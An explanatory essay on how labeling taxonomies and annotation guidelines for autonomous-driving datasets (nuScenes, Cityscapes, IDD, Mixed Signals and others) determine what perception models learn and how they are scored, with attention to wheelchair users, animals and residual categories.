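# How Labeling Taxonomies for Driving Data Specify What a Perception Model Values

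## How driving data is labeled and how a vehicle uses the labels

A labeling taxonomy for driving data is a list of classes, such as car, pedestrian and cyclist, into which people called annotators sort the objects in recordings from a vehicle's sensors. The list may also have a hierarchy (a bus is a kind of vehicle) and attributes (this pedestrian is sitting). A perception model, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, learns from the annotators' labels. The label that training and testing treat as correct is the reference label. Engineers often call it ground truth, although it is the result of a human decision.

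Whoever writes the list of labels decides which differences between objects the model is trained to learn. A value specification is anything that fixes which outcomes or errors a system treats as better, worse or equal. Whether a taxonomy is also a value specification depends partly on which of the vehicle's systems use a label and what they do differently because of it.

### From the sensors to the planner

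Companies seldom publish the details of how their driving software would handle a person standing at the roadside a few meters from a crosswalk, but Autoware, an open-source driving system, has public documentation for every step.

The cameras produce images. The lidar, a scanner that times the reflections of laser pulses, produces a point cloud, which is the set of positions where pulses hit something. At this stage, the person is a group of pixels in the images and a group of points in the cloud, without a class label.

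Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a default setup in which a neural network takes lidar points and outputs a position, shape and class for each object it finds. The network therefore determines whether something is there and what it is in the same pass, though these are separate questions. It covers a square reaching 76.8 meters from the vehicle in each direction and drops candidates that score below 0.35. A second process groups neighboring points into clusters without classifying them. If cameras are used, a cluster that falls within a camera detection gets that detection's class.

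Autoware's *Perception component design* lists the twelve possible classes: unknown, car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, and two for things the vehicle can pass over or under. There is no class for a child or a wheelchair user.

A detection covers a single moment. The tracker matches detections of the same object from successive moments, gives that object an identifier and estimates its velocity. According to Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* page, the limits on size and distance for a match depend on the class. The default table allows a pedestrian's track to continue with a bicycle detection, but not with a car detection. The tracker also runs pedestrian and bicycle motion models side by side, so that a person who gets on a bicycle can in principle remain one object.

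Path prediction uses the tracks and a map of the lanes. An earlier build of Autoware's *map_based_prediction* documentation lists the class label as a required input. The module predicts a path along the lane for a car, bus or truck on a lane, and a straight path for a pedestrian. If the pedestrian moves toward a crosswalk or stops near one, the module adds a path to the other side. According to Autoware's documentation, a newer, learned predictor publishes only objects whose label is on a configured list, so if the list contains only vehicles and pedestrians, the output excludes cyclists.

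Finally, the planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Autoware's *Perception* page specifies the message the planner receives about the person. The message contains an identifier, the probability that she exists, one or more class labels with a probability for each, her position and motion, her shape, and her predicted paths with a confidence for each. It has no field for her age or for where she is looking.

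Autoware's *Crosswalk* page describes a planner module for crosswalks that has four on/off switches, for unknown objects, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. If the switch for an object's label is on and the object's predicted path enters the area around the crosswalk, the module compares the time the object needs to reach the point of conflict with the time the vehicle needs. If the two times are close, the module plans a stop. It has no switch for objects labeled "animal", so it will not yield to them, whatever their distance or speed.

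Autoware also sends the planner the raw points of obstacles, which need no object class, so the planner can still avoid a person with the wrong label. The designers still had to choose what counts as an obstacle, and they included trees and curbs but excluded grass, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags. Commercial systems may rely less on labels. Waymo, a robotaxi company, describes its own model in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The model's perception stage passes on objects and their attributes along with embeddings, which are learned strings of numbers without class names. Waymo keeps the explicit objects partly to check the system's decisions while it drives. Other developers train systems without any class labels. Autoware is therefore good evidence that a label can change what a vehicle does, but we can't infer much from it about how often this happens in a given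 company's cars.

### What annotators produce, and under whose rules

The public dataset nuScenes shows what a label consists of. The robotaxi company nuTonomy, later Motional, recorded its 1,000 scenes in Boston and Singapore. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, explain that annotators worked on two moments per second of driving. For each object they gave:

- a class, one of 23
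- attributes for visibility, activity and pose
- an identifier that stays with the object through the scene
- a box in three dimensions, with a position, a size and a heading

Each track has a single class that does not change over time. The dataset excludes any box that contains no lidar or radar points, since the object is probably hidden or far away.

A mask is more precise than a box because it marks which pixels or lidar points belong to an object, and so follows its outline. Waymo added masks to its public dataset in 2022, citing the important information that boxes can leave out. It also added key points on the human body, which can capture a cyclist's turn signal. A model trained only on boxes is not directly taught outlines or body positions.

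Annotators apply a taxonomy by following an annotation guideline, a set of written instructions. Waymo's *Perception* page lists four classes for its lidar boxes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. The class names alone don't settle whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, or whether the box around a car includes an open door. Such details belong in the guideline, and Waymo keeps its label specifications in a separate document. A rule that settles a doubtful case is called an edge-case rule. Because these rules can differ, two datasets with identical class lists can put the same person in different classes.

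The people who write these rules often aren't the ones who apply them. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people along the European supply chain. The carmaker is at the top. Its direct suppliers, called Tier 1, deliver whole systems such as perception sensors, and Tier 2 companies supply Tier 1. The annotation company in the study was a Tier 2 supplier, so its annotators were two contracts away from the carmaker. Companies typically write the guideline with annotators and domain experts, keep it under version control and revise it as problems are reported.

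Outsiders rarely see how well labels are checked. Scale AI, an annotation company, labeled the nuScenes dataset and put the labels through several rounds of checks that it did not document. Fong and colleagues say such undocumented checks are normal for the field. Their team then reviewed the tracks again and found missing annotations.

### How a model learns from a reference label

Suppose the taxonomy has three classes, and the model gives the person at the roadside a probability of 0.7 for pedestrian, 0.2 for cyclist and 0.1 for vehicle. The reference label is "pedestrian". Training needs a number for how wrong the model was, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

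loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the reference class)

If the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7 and the reference label is "pedestrian", the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. At a probability of 0.99, the loss would be 0.01. If the reference label were "cyclist", to which the model gave 0.2, the loss would be −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. Over many repetitions, the model learns to give high probability to whatever class the annotators chose.

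The formula doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake on the road. If the model swapped its last two figures, giving 0.2 to vehicle and 0.1 to cyclist, the loss would still be 0.36, although mistaking a person for a vehicle is presumably worse than mistaking one for a cyclist. The loss stays the same because the label is a row of zeros with a single one at the true class. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* chapter explains that this format avoids imposing a false order on the classes. The format also treats every wrong class as equally wrong. Developers can add weights that penalize some errors more than others, but they then have to specify which errors those are.

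The classification loss does not penalize a model for failing to distinguish objects within a class. If the guideline puts a walking adult and a child on a scooter under "pedestrian", the model can classify both correctly without telling them apart. It may still learn to distinguish them, because they differ in size and speed and a detector must also learn to predict bounding boxes.

### How a test scores the model

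Testing also uses reference labels, but on recordings that the model did not train on. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the same class as a reference box and lies close enough to it. A common measure of closeness is intersection over union, which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together.

Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the labeled objects that the model found. Suppose a test scene has four labeled pedestrians and the model reports five, which are ranked here by its confidence:

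| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.3 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

A developer who accepts only detections scored above 0.7 gets perfect precision but misses half the pedestrians. Accepting every detection finds three of the four, with two false alarms. Average precision summarizes the whole ranking in one number. In its simplest form, it is the average, over all four pedestrians, of the precision at the rank where the model found each one, counting zero for any it missed: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69.

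Suppose the "false alarm" at rank 3 was a person in a wheelchair, whom the guideline places in another class. Under a guideline that counts her as a pedestrian, the scene has five labeled pedestrians and the first four detections are all correct. Average precision for the same detections in the same scene becomes (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.80.

Benchmarks usually average this figure over the classes, which gives mean average precision. Each class has equal weight, regardless of how many objects it contains or how much harm a missed detection could cause. If the classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, people outside cars account for two thirds of the score. If pedestrian and cyclist are merged, that share falls to half. Reporting each class separately is not obviously better. KITTI, an influential dataset from 2012, does this, and Fong and colleagues observe that most papers therefore compared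 results only on cars and neglected the rare classes.

The nuScenes benchmark also has a measure closer to driving. It compares what a planner would do given the model's detections with what it would do given the human labels, and a score of zero means a perfect detector. This accounts for which errors matter to the vehicle's path. But the measure still treats the human labels as correct, so it would not reveal an error in the labeling guideline.

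### Automatic labeling

Drawing boxes by hand is slow and expensive, and by 2026 machines draw many of them. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a split between huge training datasets, which are labeled automatically because human labeling costs too much at the scale of a vehicle fleet, and small evaluation datasets, which people label or check carefully. In the group's own dataset, software produces draft labels for traffic signs and people verify them, while annotators still enter lanes and their connections by hand.

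Unlike the software in the car, a labeling program doesn't have to work in real time, and it can use later frames to identify an object in an earlier one. Some programs also use extra sensors. Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026), in *Drones as Annotators*, combined drone images with lidar from the ground to draw vehicle boxes. Detectors trained on these labels stayed competitive with detectors trained on manual ones, as long as the test required only moderate overlap between boxes. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) reports cases, such as partly hidden vehicles, in which a vision-language model that recognized the make and model gave more accurate dimensions than human annotators with lidar.

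Yuan (2026), in *Closing the Ground-Truth Gap in Physical AI*, reports that automatic labeling at PlusAI, a company that develops self-driving trucks and sells such labels, has about ten times the throughput of manual work, and that roughly 98% of the labels pass the company's own first check. Yuan also points out that developers of systems trained to go straight from sensors to driving actions still need labels to evaluate those systems and to find rare situations in the recordings.

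An automatic labeler still has to get its classes from a taxonomy. The pipeline in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) runs several detectors trained on older datasets, including nuScenes and Waymo's, then merges their output and uses it as training data with no manual correction. The framework it extends discarded cyclists during refinement, so the developers had to change it to keep them. Human reviewers catch many errors, but they normally check labels against the same scheme that produced them. For the *nuReasoning* (2026) dataset, one expert corrected the machine's labels and a second audited the result, but the paper acknowledges that such review cannot eliminate the scheme's biases.

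Training and test labels usually come from the same guideline, whether people or a model apply it. For *CARD* (2026), a dataset of road surfaces, annotators drew boxes around potholes and speed bumps in a random 40% of the selected images, then randomly split those images into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. A detector trained on the 70% split proposed boxes for the other 60% of the selected images. The stated aim was for the final labels to follow the definitions used in the hand-labeled set. If those definitions leave out some kind of road damage, it goes unlabeled in both the training and test images, so the test doesn't penalize a detector for missing that damage and counts a false alarm if the detector reports it.

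## Class lists: what is merged, split and left out

Ideally, a class list is a partition, meaning that every object falls into exactly one class. When annotators give two objects the same class, any part of a driving system that receives only the class cannot tell them apart.

A class list can merge two kinds of object into one class, split one class into several, or leave a kind of object out. Objects left out can still appear on the road, and they form a group of their own, in which a fallen branch and a stray dog may count as the same thing.

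Classes are easier to merge later than to split. Anyone with labels for "adult" and "child" can turn both into "pedestrian" with a line of code, but splitting "pedestrian" again requires somebody to look at every pedestrian in the recordings. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of Indian traffic from fixed street cameras, has 14 vehicle classes, four of which are types of car (hatchback, sedan, sport utility and multi-utility vehicle). A researcher can merge these four into "car" to compare results with a coarser dataset. *BMD-45* bases its classes on vehicle regulations and manufacturers' market segments. Those categories were not designed to predict how a vehicle moves, and a hatchback and a sedan drive in much the same way.

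### How nuScenes gets from 23 classes to 10

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a detection benchmark that scores 10 classes, although the annotators labeled 23. A later tracking benchmark scores 7. The table shows where each annotated class goes. Its box counts come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a third-party data card that reproduces the dataset's statistics.

| Detection class | Annotated classes, with number of boxes | Scored in tracking? |
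|---|---|---|
| car | car 493,322 | yes |
| pedestrian | adult 208,240; construction worker 9,161; child 2,066; police officer 727 | yes |
| barrier | barrier 152,087 | no |
| traffic cone | traffic cone 97,959 | no |
| truck | truck 88,519 | yes |
| trailer | trailer 24,860 | yes |
| bus | rigid bus 14,501; bendy bus 1,820 | yes |
| construction vehicle | construction vehicle 14,671 | no |
| motorcycle | motorcycle 12,617 | yes |
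| bicycle | bicycle 11,859 | yes |
| void | pushable/pullable 24,605; debris 3,016; bicycle rack 2,713; stroller 1,072; animal 787; police car 638; wheelchair 503; personal mobility 395; ambulance 49 | no |

The last row lists the void classes, which annotators marked but the benchmark leaves out. "Personal mobility" means small devices such as kick scooters. The counts add up to 1,166,187, while the makers give a total of 1.4 million boxes, probably because the counts exclude the test recordings, which contain about 15% of the frames.

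According to its supplement, *nuScenes* merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, because some had only a handful. For tracking, it also omitted three classes of mostly static objects.

This rule doesn't fully account for the table. The "pushable/pullable" class, for things a person can push or pull, has 24,605 boxes, slightly more than bicycles and motorcycles combined. By the stated threshold, it should have been an eleventh detection class. Neither the supplement nor the later review by Fong and colleagues explains the exception. The makers may have had a sensible reason other than the one they gave, such as thinking these objects too varied for a detector to learn or too unimportant to score.

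The threshold also can't be the whole reason why the benchmark includes police officers but not wheelchair users. Police officers have 727 boxes and children 2,066, both far below 10,000, but the makers kept them because they judged them similar to adults. They left out wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices, even though the dataset's own hierarchy puts "human.pedestrian.wheelchair" in the same branch as "human.pedestrian.adult". Merging the whole branch would have added 1,970 boxes to a class of 220,194, an increase of 0.9%. The makers therefore also had to decide which classes were similar enough to merge. They made the same kind of decision about vehicles, merging 1,820 bendy buses with the rigid ones but not merging police cars and ambulances with the cars and trucks.

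There is a good statistical argument against making wheelchairs a separate class. The counts are of boxes, and an object gets a new box at each labeled moment, twice per second. An object that stays in view for a whole 20-second scene produces about 40 boxes. The 503 wheelchair boxes could therefore come from as few as 13 wheelchairs, and the 49 ambulance boxes from two ambulances. If wheelchairs are equally common in the test recordings, their score might depend on two or three wheelchairs and would be mostly noise. Mean average precision gives every class the same weight, so this noisy score would affect the headline result as much as the score for cars.

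But this is no argument against merging wheelchair users with pedestrians, or against publishing a noisy figure separately. One could object to merging for other reasons, since a wheelchair has a different shape from a walking person and a stroller may be empty. Merging ambulances with trucks would likewise lose the distinction that matters to other drivers. Merging would therefore lose some information, but making a class void removes it from the task altogether.

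Caesar and colleagues selected scenes partly because they contained rare classes. Their two examples are ambulances and animals, and the benchmark leaves out both. The download still includes the boxes for these classes, and Fong and colleagues count the broad taxonomy among the dataset's strengths because users can focus on rare classes, though they may not do so. The same review mentions nuImages, a companion dataset of still images, whose attributes record flashing emergency lights and sitting pedestrians. Fong and colleagues consider these attributes helpful for automated driving but know of no study that trains a model to predict them. The data card describes wheelchair use as "not explicitly categorized" and age as not annotated, although its table has rows for wheelchairs and children.

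### Differences that survive as attributes

A difference within a class can still matter if annotators record it as an attribute and the benchmark scores it. For example, nuScenes has no class for cyclists. A ridden bicycle and one chained to a post are both labeled "bicycle", and annotators use an attribute to record whether there is a rider. The data card lists roughly 24,700 attribute labels for bicycles and motorcycles, and 70% of them are "without rider".

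We can work out what this distinction is worth in the benchmark. Caesar and colleagues rank detectors by the nuScenes detection score:

score = (5 × mAP + P + S + O + V + A) / 10

Here mAP is mean average precision, and the other five terms measure how well the detector estimates position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes. Each is one minus the average error, which is capped at one. The attribute term counts for a tenth of the score and is averaged over the eight classes that have attributes. An otherwise perfect detector that is always wrong about whether a bicycle has a rider loses an eighth of that tenth, or 1.25 points out of 100, while one that misses every bicycle loses at least 5 points.

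That is a small penalty for confusing a parked bicycle with a moving cyclist. The velocity term would catch some of these mistakes, but not when the cyclist is waiting at a light, since neither bicycle is moving. If the makers had split ridden and parked bicycles into two classes, confusing them would have reduced average precision, which makes up half of the score.

### Four road users in six class lists

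Other datasets divide the same street into different classes. The comparison below uses a wheelchair user, a person standing on a scooter, an animal, and an auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled motor taxi common in South Asia.

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which presents the Waymo Open Dataset, describes lidar boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines classes for individual pixels of European street images. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* page lists 26 classes for Argoverse 2, a dataset from the former self-driving company Argo AI. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) presents 10,004 labeled images from in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore. *Mixed Signals* combines lidar from several vehicles and a roadside unit. It has ten classes,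 which its benchmark reduces to vehicles, bikes and pedestrians.

| Class list | Wheelchair user | Person on a standing scooter | Animal | Auto-rickshaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes benchmark | void | void | void | none named |
| Waymo boxes | depends on the guideline | depends on the guideline | no class | presumably vehicle |
| Cityscapes | rider | rider | void | void, read literally |
| Argoverse 2 | wheelchair, but unclear for the person | wheeled rider | dog only | unclear |
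| IDD | probably rider | probably rider | animal | auto-rickshaw |
| Mixed Signals | none that fits | portable personal mobility vehicle | no class | none named |

Wheelchair users are classified differently in almost every row. Cityscapes defines a "person" as a human who would mainly rely on their legs to move, and a "rider" as one who relies on a device. A wheelchair user is therefore in the same class as a motorcyclist, someone on a horse and the driver of a convertible. The driver of a closed car is labeled as part of the car, because annotators treat whatever is visible through a window as belonging to the object around it. The distinction between person and rider is consistent and good for some purposes, since people on wheels roll and turn but can't step sideways like people on foot. However, it also puts someone moving at walking pace in the same class as someone who may be traveling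 at 50 kilometers an hour.

Argoverse 2 has a "wheelchair" class, which also includes slow, seated mobility scooters. Its definition describes the chair. A person on a "wheeled device" is a "wheeled rider", but a wheeled device is defined as something without a more specific class, and a wheelchair has one. The published definitions therefore don't make clear which class the person in the chair belongs to. Mixed Signals defines a pedestrian as an individual traveling on foot, and none of its other classes comes close to describing a wheelchair user. It does have a class for small electric vehicles that resemble golf carts, because the project used two of them to collect data and they appeared in the other sensors' scans.

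This pattern extends beyond six lists. Zhang (2021), in *X World*, reports that no large, standardized vision benchmark had tasks relating to people with disabilities, and offers a simulator as a partial remedy. Zhang argues that without such a benchmark, researchers can't do even a preliminary analysis of questions such as how well a model outlines a person partly hidden by a wheelchair.

One reason to split a class can be that the road users in it behave differently. Argo AI and the League of American Bicyclists published technical guidelines for self-driving developers, which a post on the forum Tesla Motors Club reproduces. The first guideline is that cyclists should be a distinct class because they behave differently from scooter users and pedestrians. Argo's own list has separate classes for "bicyclist", "motorcyclist" and "wheeled rider". Behavior seems a better basis for a class than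 appearance or market segment, because it is what a planner needs to predict. Cyclists also had an organization, the League, to make this argument for them.

Each additional class, however, gives annotators another distinction to make. In *Mixed Signals*, the published definitions put electric bikes under "bicycle" and mopeds under "motorcycle/motorized bike". The instructions to annotators put electric bikes under "motorcycle/motorized bike" and mopeds under "portable personal mobility vehicle", together with Segways. A user who relies on the published definitions may therefore misread the labels. If the benchmark puts all of these into "bike", the contradiction does not show in the scores.

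Varma and colleagues found that they couldn't define caravan, trailer or parking area precisely enough for Indian roads, so they built a four-level hierarchy with 30, 26, 16 and 7 classes. Each coarser class combines finer labels that are hard to tell apart. Coarser classes are easier to get right, and one of their networks had a pixel-level intersection over union, averaged over classes, of 66.6% with 26 classes, 72.6% with 16 and 85.9% with 7. *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) lists "living things" as one of the seven top-level classes, so scores at that level don't penalize a model for mistaking a pedestrian for an animal.

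At the finest level, though, Varma and colleagues kept a separate class for animals, which cover very few pixels in their images. They explain that animals are rare but important for navigation. The nuScenes threshold, by contrast, removed rare classes unless they resembled another class. To handle rare classes, the IDD team tried many random divisions of the recordings until each of the 30 classes had roughly 70% of its pixels in training, 10% in validation and 20% in testing. This ensures that the test set includes some animals, even though they remain rare in the dataset.

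Geography doesn't fully explain this contrast. The IDD paper shows a herd of buffaloes on the road at dusk, which would not be seen in Boston, but nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, still has 787 boxes labeled as animals. Cityscapes puts animals in a void class called "dynamic", along with luggage, chairs and movable trash bins, so it scores the rider of a horse but not the horse. Waymo has categories for ground animals and birds in its image masks, but no animal class for its lidar boxes. Argoverse 2 has a "dog" class, defined as any member of the canine family, but no class that covers deer.

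Whether a class list includes auto-rickshaws depends largely on where the data comes from. Varma and colleagues cite the large variation among auto-rickshaws as a reason for labeling them, and note that they behave very differently from cars and are less likely to follow traffic discipline. Under the Argoverse 2 definitions, an auto-rickshaw could be a "regular vehicle", if annotators consider it conventionally sized, or a "wheeled device", a class whose examples range from skateboards to golf carts. It has three wheels, so it can't be a motorcycle, which has two, or a "large vehicle", which has at least four. A developer can ignore this question in Pittsburgh but would have to settle it before using the same class list in Bangalore, where auto-rickshaws are common.

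### Residual categories

The "wheeled device" class is partly a residual category, for whatever fits no other class. Nearly every class list has one. BMD-45 has "unclassified", and Waymo's list of its 23 lidar segmentation classes includes "other vehicle" and "undefined". The *Waymo Open Dataset* page of py123d, a toolkit for reading driving datasets, gives a list of box labels that begins with "unknown". An "other" class figured in the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in 2018.

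The best-known study of such categories is Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), whose main examples are the International Classification of Diseases, the classification of nursing work, and race classification in South Africa under apartheid. They describe an ideal classification as one with consistent principles, mutually exclusive categories and complete coverage, which is close to the definition of a partition. No working system they looked at met that standard. A coroner, for example, has to write something on every death certificate, and real systems cover every case only by using categories such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified", so a residual category isn't evidence of carelessness.

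Bowker and Star are interested in what ends up in residual categories. An observer may use one because they couldn't tell what something was, or because they knew but the list had no place for it, and the completed form doesn't show which. The Cityscapes class "static" is defined to include both areas that are hard to identify because of distance or occlusion and clearly visible objects such as street lights and the backs of traffic signs. A developer who wanted to know which void pixels came from poor visibility and which from the class list would have to go back to the images.

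A developer can reduce the first kind of residue with better cameras and more careful annotators, but the second kind shrinks only if somebody changes the class list.

IDD has several residual classes, called fall-back labels, for highly ambiguous objects. At the finest level of the hierarchy, "vehicle fall-back" also includes all trailers, because they had few pixels, mostly from a few drives. The class therefore mixes vehicles that annotators couldn't classify with vehicles they could. It was one of four classes on which the network scored below 25%. The other three were bicycle, traffic light and fence, which are ordinary classes, so the low score could have more to do with size or rarity than with the mix of vehicles in the class.

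Bowker and Star also wrote about people who fit none of the categories. Under apartheid, a person's official race determined where they could live and whom they could marry. Officials reclassified some people, which sometimes separated them from their families. Bowker and Star use "torque" to describe how a life gets twisted when it doesn't match the classification imposed on it. Their evidence is strong for classifications that institutions apply to named individuals over many years.

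A box in a training set has much less power over the person it labels, because nobody keeps a file on a particular wheelchair user or looks up her label. But we can still expect that if a class list is written around common cases, the leftovers won't be a random sample of the world, so they are worth checking. The nuScenes void row is consistent with this, since it contains all three classes for people with wheeled equipment, along with debris and bicycle racks. We can't tell from a dozen class lists whether any vehicle treats such people worse, because that depends on how a developer trains on the leftovers and what the planner does with an object it can't classify.

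### Who needs the categories to be the same

A 1990s dispute about office software bears on why class lists are so rigid. The Coordinator was a messaging program in which users marked their messages by intent, for example as a request or a promise. Its categories came from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics*, argued that this choice of theory brought "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". Winograd (1994), one of the approach's originators, replied that she had misunderstood what the theory was for. He wrote that it was a structure for communicating and keeping records, like accounting procedures, and not a complete model of how people behave. Large, dispersed organizations need that kind of uniformity because their members can't clear up every ambiguity in person.

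Winograd's point applies to driving data almost unchanged. Interviews by Saeeda and colleagues showed that annotators may be two contracts away from the carmaker. They can't ask the engineers about every scooter they're unsure how to label, and labels they improvised would be useless for training. This is a good reason to have one fixed list, but it doesn't favor any particular list. A uniform rule that labels wheelchair users as pedestrians would coordinate annotators as well as one that labels them void.

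Suchman's *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995) answered that people who design systems for organizations are also designing organizational life. The corresponding claim about driving would be that people who write class lists are also, to some extent, designing traffic. Autoware's crosswalk module, which has a switch for pedestrians but none for animals, shows how that could happen. Class lists are less intrusive than The Coordinator, because office workers had to change how they wrote to use the program, whereas people in a dataset's images do not have to do anything to be labeled. But class lists are also harder to contest, because the office workers could see the categories and complain about them, while a pedestrian in Singapore does not know that she has been sorted.

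For *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), whose title alludes to Suchman's, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton collected about 500 computer-vision datasets. They sampled 114 of the publications that introduced these datasets and analyzed how each described collecting and labeling the data. They concluded that dataset creators value efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over acknowledging their own standpoint, and work on models over work on data.

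Their evidence is what authors chose to publish, so it is better evidence of the field's norms than of what happened in any one project. A team may have argued for weeks over its class list and then given it one sentence. The nuScenes supplement describes the reduction from 23 classes to 10 in two sentences, with no explanation for the largest void class. That fits the finding about efficiency, but it fits equally well with a page limit and a reasonable worry about small samples.

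IDD is a closer parallel to the finding about universality. Varma and colleagues created the dataset because European class lists didn't suit Indian roads. But before labeling any IDD images, their annotators had to relabel Cityscapes images and study where they had differed from the original labels, until they matched more than 95% of them. This probably made the labels more consistent, and it made comparison between the two datasets fairer. It also meant the annotators learned what a rider or a sidewalk is from European streets. Cityscapes had no labels for auto-rickshaws and animals, so for those the annotators had to rely on a written description and some example images.

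## Edge-case rules and who writes them

A class name is enough for easy cases, such as an adult walking along the sidewalk. The *Mixed Signals* definition of a pedestrian, someone traveling on foot, covers most of the people an annotator will see but is less help with a man sitting on a bench or a child on her father's shoulders. Without a rule for these cases, the annotator has to improvise, and a colleague may improvise differently.

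Edge-case rules deal with four questions:

- identity: which class does this belong to?
- unity: is it one object or several?
- existence: should annotators label it at all?
- visibility: have the sensors picked up enough of it?

### Which class, and how many objects

A person pushing a bicycle looks much like a cyclist but moves like a pedestrian. Under the Cityscapes legs-or-device test, she is a "person" and her bicycle gets a separate label. The test is about how somebody would move, so it also works for people standing still. A cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot on the ground is a "rider" because she will pedal away.

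Other identity rules are less consistent. The published *Mixed Signals* definitions put pickup trucks under "truck", but the instructions to annotators put all personal and recreational vehicles under "car", which would include many pickups. The instructions also exclude speed bumps and raised crosswalks from "car", probably because an annotator or a labeling program had already drawn a box around one.

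Unity rules matter most for things that bend, carry other things or have people on them. The nuScenes annotator instructions, which Caesar and colleagues published with the dataset, call for a separate box around each section of a bendy bus, so the dataset's count of bendy-bus boxes is a count of sections, not whole buses. Boxes are rigid, and a single box around a turning bus would cover a lot of empty road. But separate boxes turn one bus into two objects, which a planner could then predict will move independently. A Cruise robotaxi's collision with a bendy bus in 2023 showed that it matters how a driving system represents the bus's two halves.

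In *Mixed Signals*, the box around a vehicle includes anyone in or on it. A woman on a bicycle is one object labeled "bicycle", and no label records that a human is there. The only attribute in the instructions is whether the object is moving, so a waiting cyclist and an empty bicycle can have the same class and attribute, although the cyclist's box will be taller. Annotators also draw a single box around a pedestrian and their stroller, so a child in it has no label either.

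*Mixed Signals* combines lidars whose timing differs slightly, so a fast car can appear in two places at once. Annotators fit the box to one sensor's points, preferably the roadside unit's, and ignore the others.

### Whether to label it, and how much must be visible

The nuScenes instructions treat a mannequin as an adult pedestrian. One argument for this rule is that a mannequin on the sidewalk has the size and shape of a person, so a detector that learns to ignore it may also learn to ignore a person who is standing very still. Braking for a mannequin does less harm than failing to detect a person. But a car that slows down for every shop display would be annoying and might get hit from behind. Posters and reflections are different because a person can appear in the camera image where the lidar measures a flat surface or an impossible position. Annotators for *Mixed Signals* leave reflections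 unlabeled.

An existence rule can also apply to a place. Waymo marks some areas as "No Label Zones", such as the opposite side of a highway. *Mixed Signals* could have excluded zones too, but it labels everything, including car parks.

A rule about heading can also decide which objects get labeled. Every box needs a heading, but a traffic cone has no front. According to Fong and colleagues, nuScenes defines the front of a cone or barrier as the side facing the main road the vehicle is driving on. *Mixed Signals* instead instructs annotators not to label cones or anything else without a front. The dataset has no class for cones, so the team may already have decided to leave them out. But if someone reused the instructions for a dataset about roadworks, the heading rule would exclude cones, which are an important class there.

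Visibility rules are often numeric. nuScenes requires at least one lidar or radar point, while the *Mixed Signals* instructions require at least ten. Oddly, the instructions give this minimum in answer to whether annotators should label objects that only two-dimensional sensors can see, even though such objects would have no lidar points.

A ten-point minimum doesn't mention any class, but it affects some classes more than others. A lidar sends out pulses at roughly fixed angles, so the number that hit an object grows with the area it presents and falls with the square of its distance:

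points ≈ k × A / d²

Here A is the visible area, d is the distance, and k depends on the lidar. Setting the number of points to ten and solving for d gives the distance at which an object drops out of the labels:

d = √(k × A / 10)

If an adult drops out of the labels at 50 meters, a child with half the visible area drops out at 50/√2, or about 35 meters. A car at 50 kilometers an hour covers that distance in two and a half seconds. Small road users therefore disappear from the labels at shorter distances than large ones. This may do little harm in *Mixed Signals*, where several lidars contribute points to the same scene, and an annotator probably couldn't recognize a child from six points anyway. The same minimum would matter more with a single sparse lidar.

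Guidelines also differ on what to do with the hidden part of an object. Waymo's camera boxes cover only the visible part. In *Mixed Signals*, annotators draw the box at the object's realistic size, using points from other moments if necessary. Fong and colleagues describe how annotators boxed vehicles beyond the lidar's range. They took the width from the camera, the distance from radar, and the length, which they often couldn't see, from what they knew about the typical size of that type of vehicle. The choice of class therefore partly determines the size of the box for these vehicles.

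### Four cases under two guidelines

The table applies the Cityscapes definitions and the *Mixed Signals* instructions to one case of each kind.

| Case | Cityscapes | *Mixed Signals* |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: person pushing a bicycle | person, and a separate bicycle | pedestrian, but unclear whether the bicycle gets its own box |
| Unity: person riding a bicycle | rider, and a separate bicycle | one box, labeled bicycle |
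| Existence: driver visible through a car window | part of the car | part of the car |
| Visibility: distant object that nobody can identify | void | no label, or "unsure" |

Both sets of rules treat the driver the same way, and both count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian. But *Mixed Signals* has no rule for the bicycle itself. By analogy with strollers, it would go in the pedestrian's box. An annotator could just as well draw two boxes, reasoning that a bicycle has its own class and a stroller doesn't.

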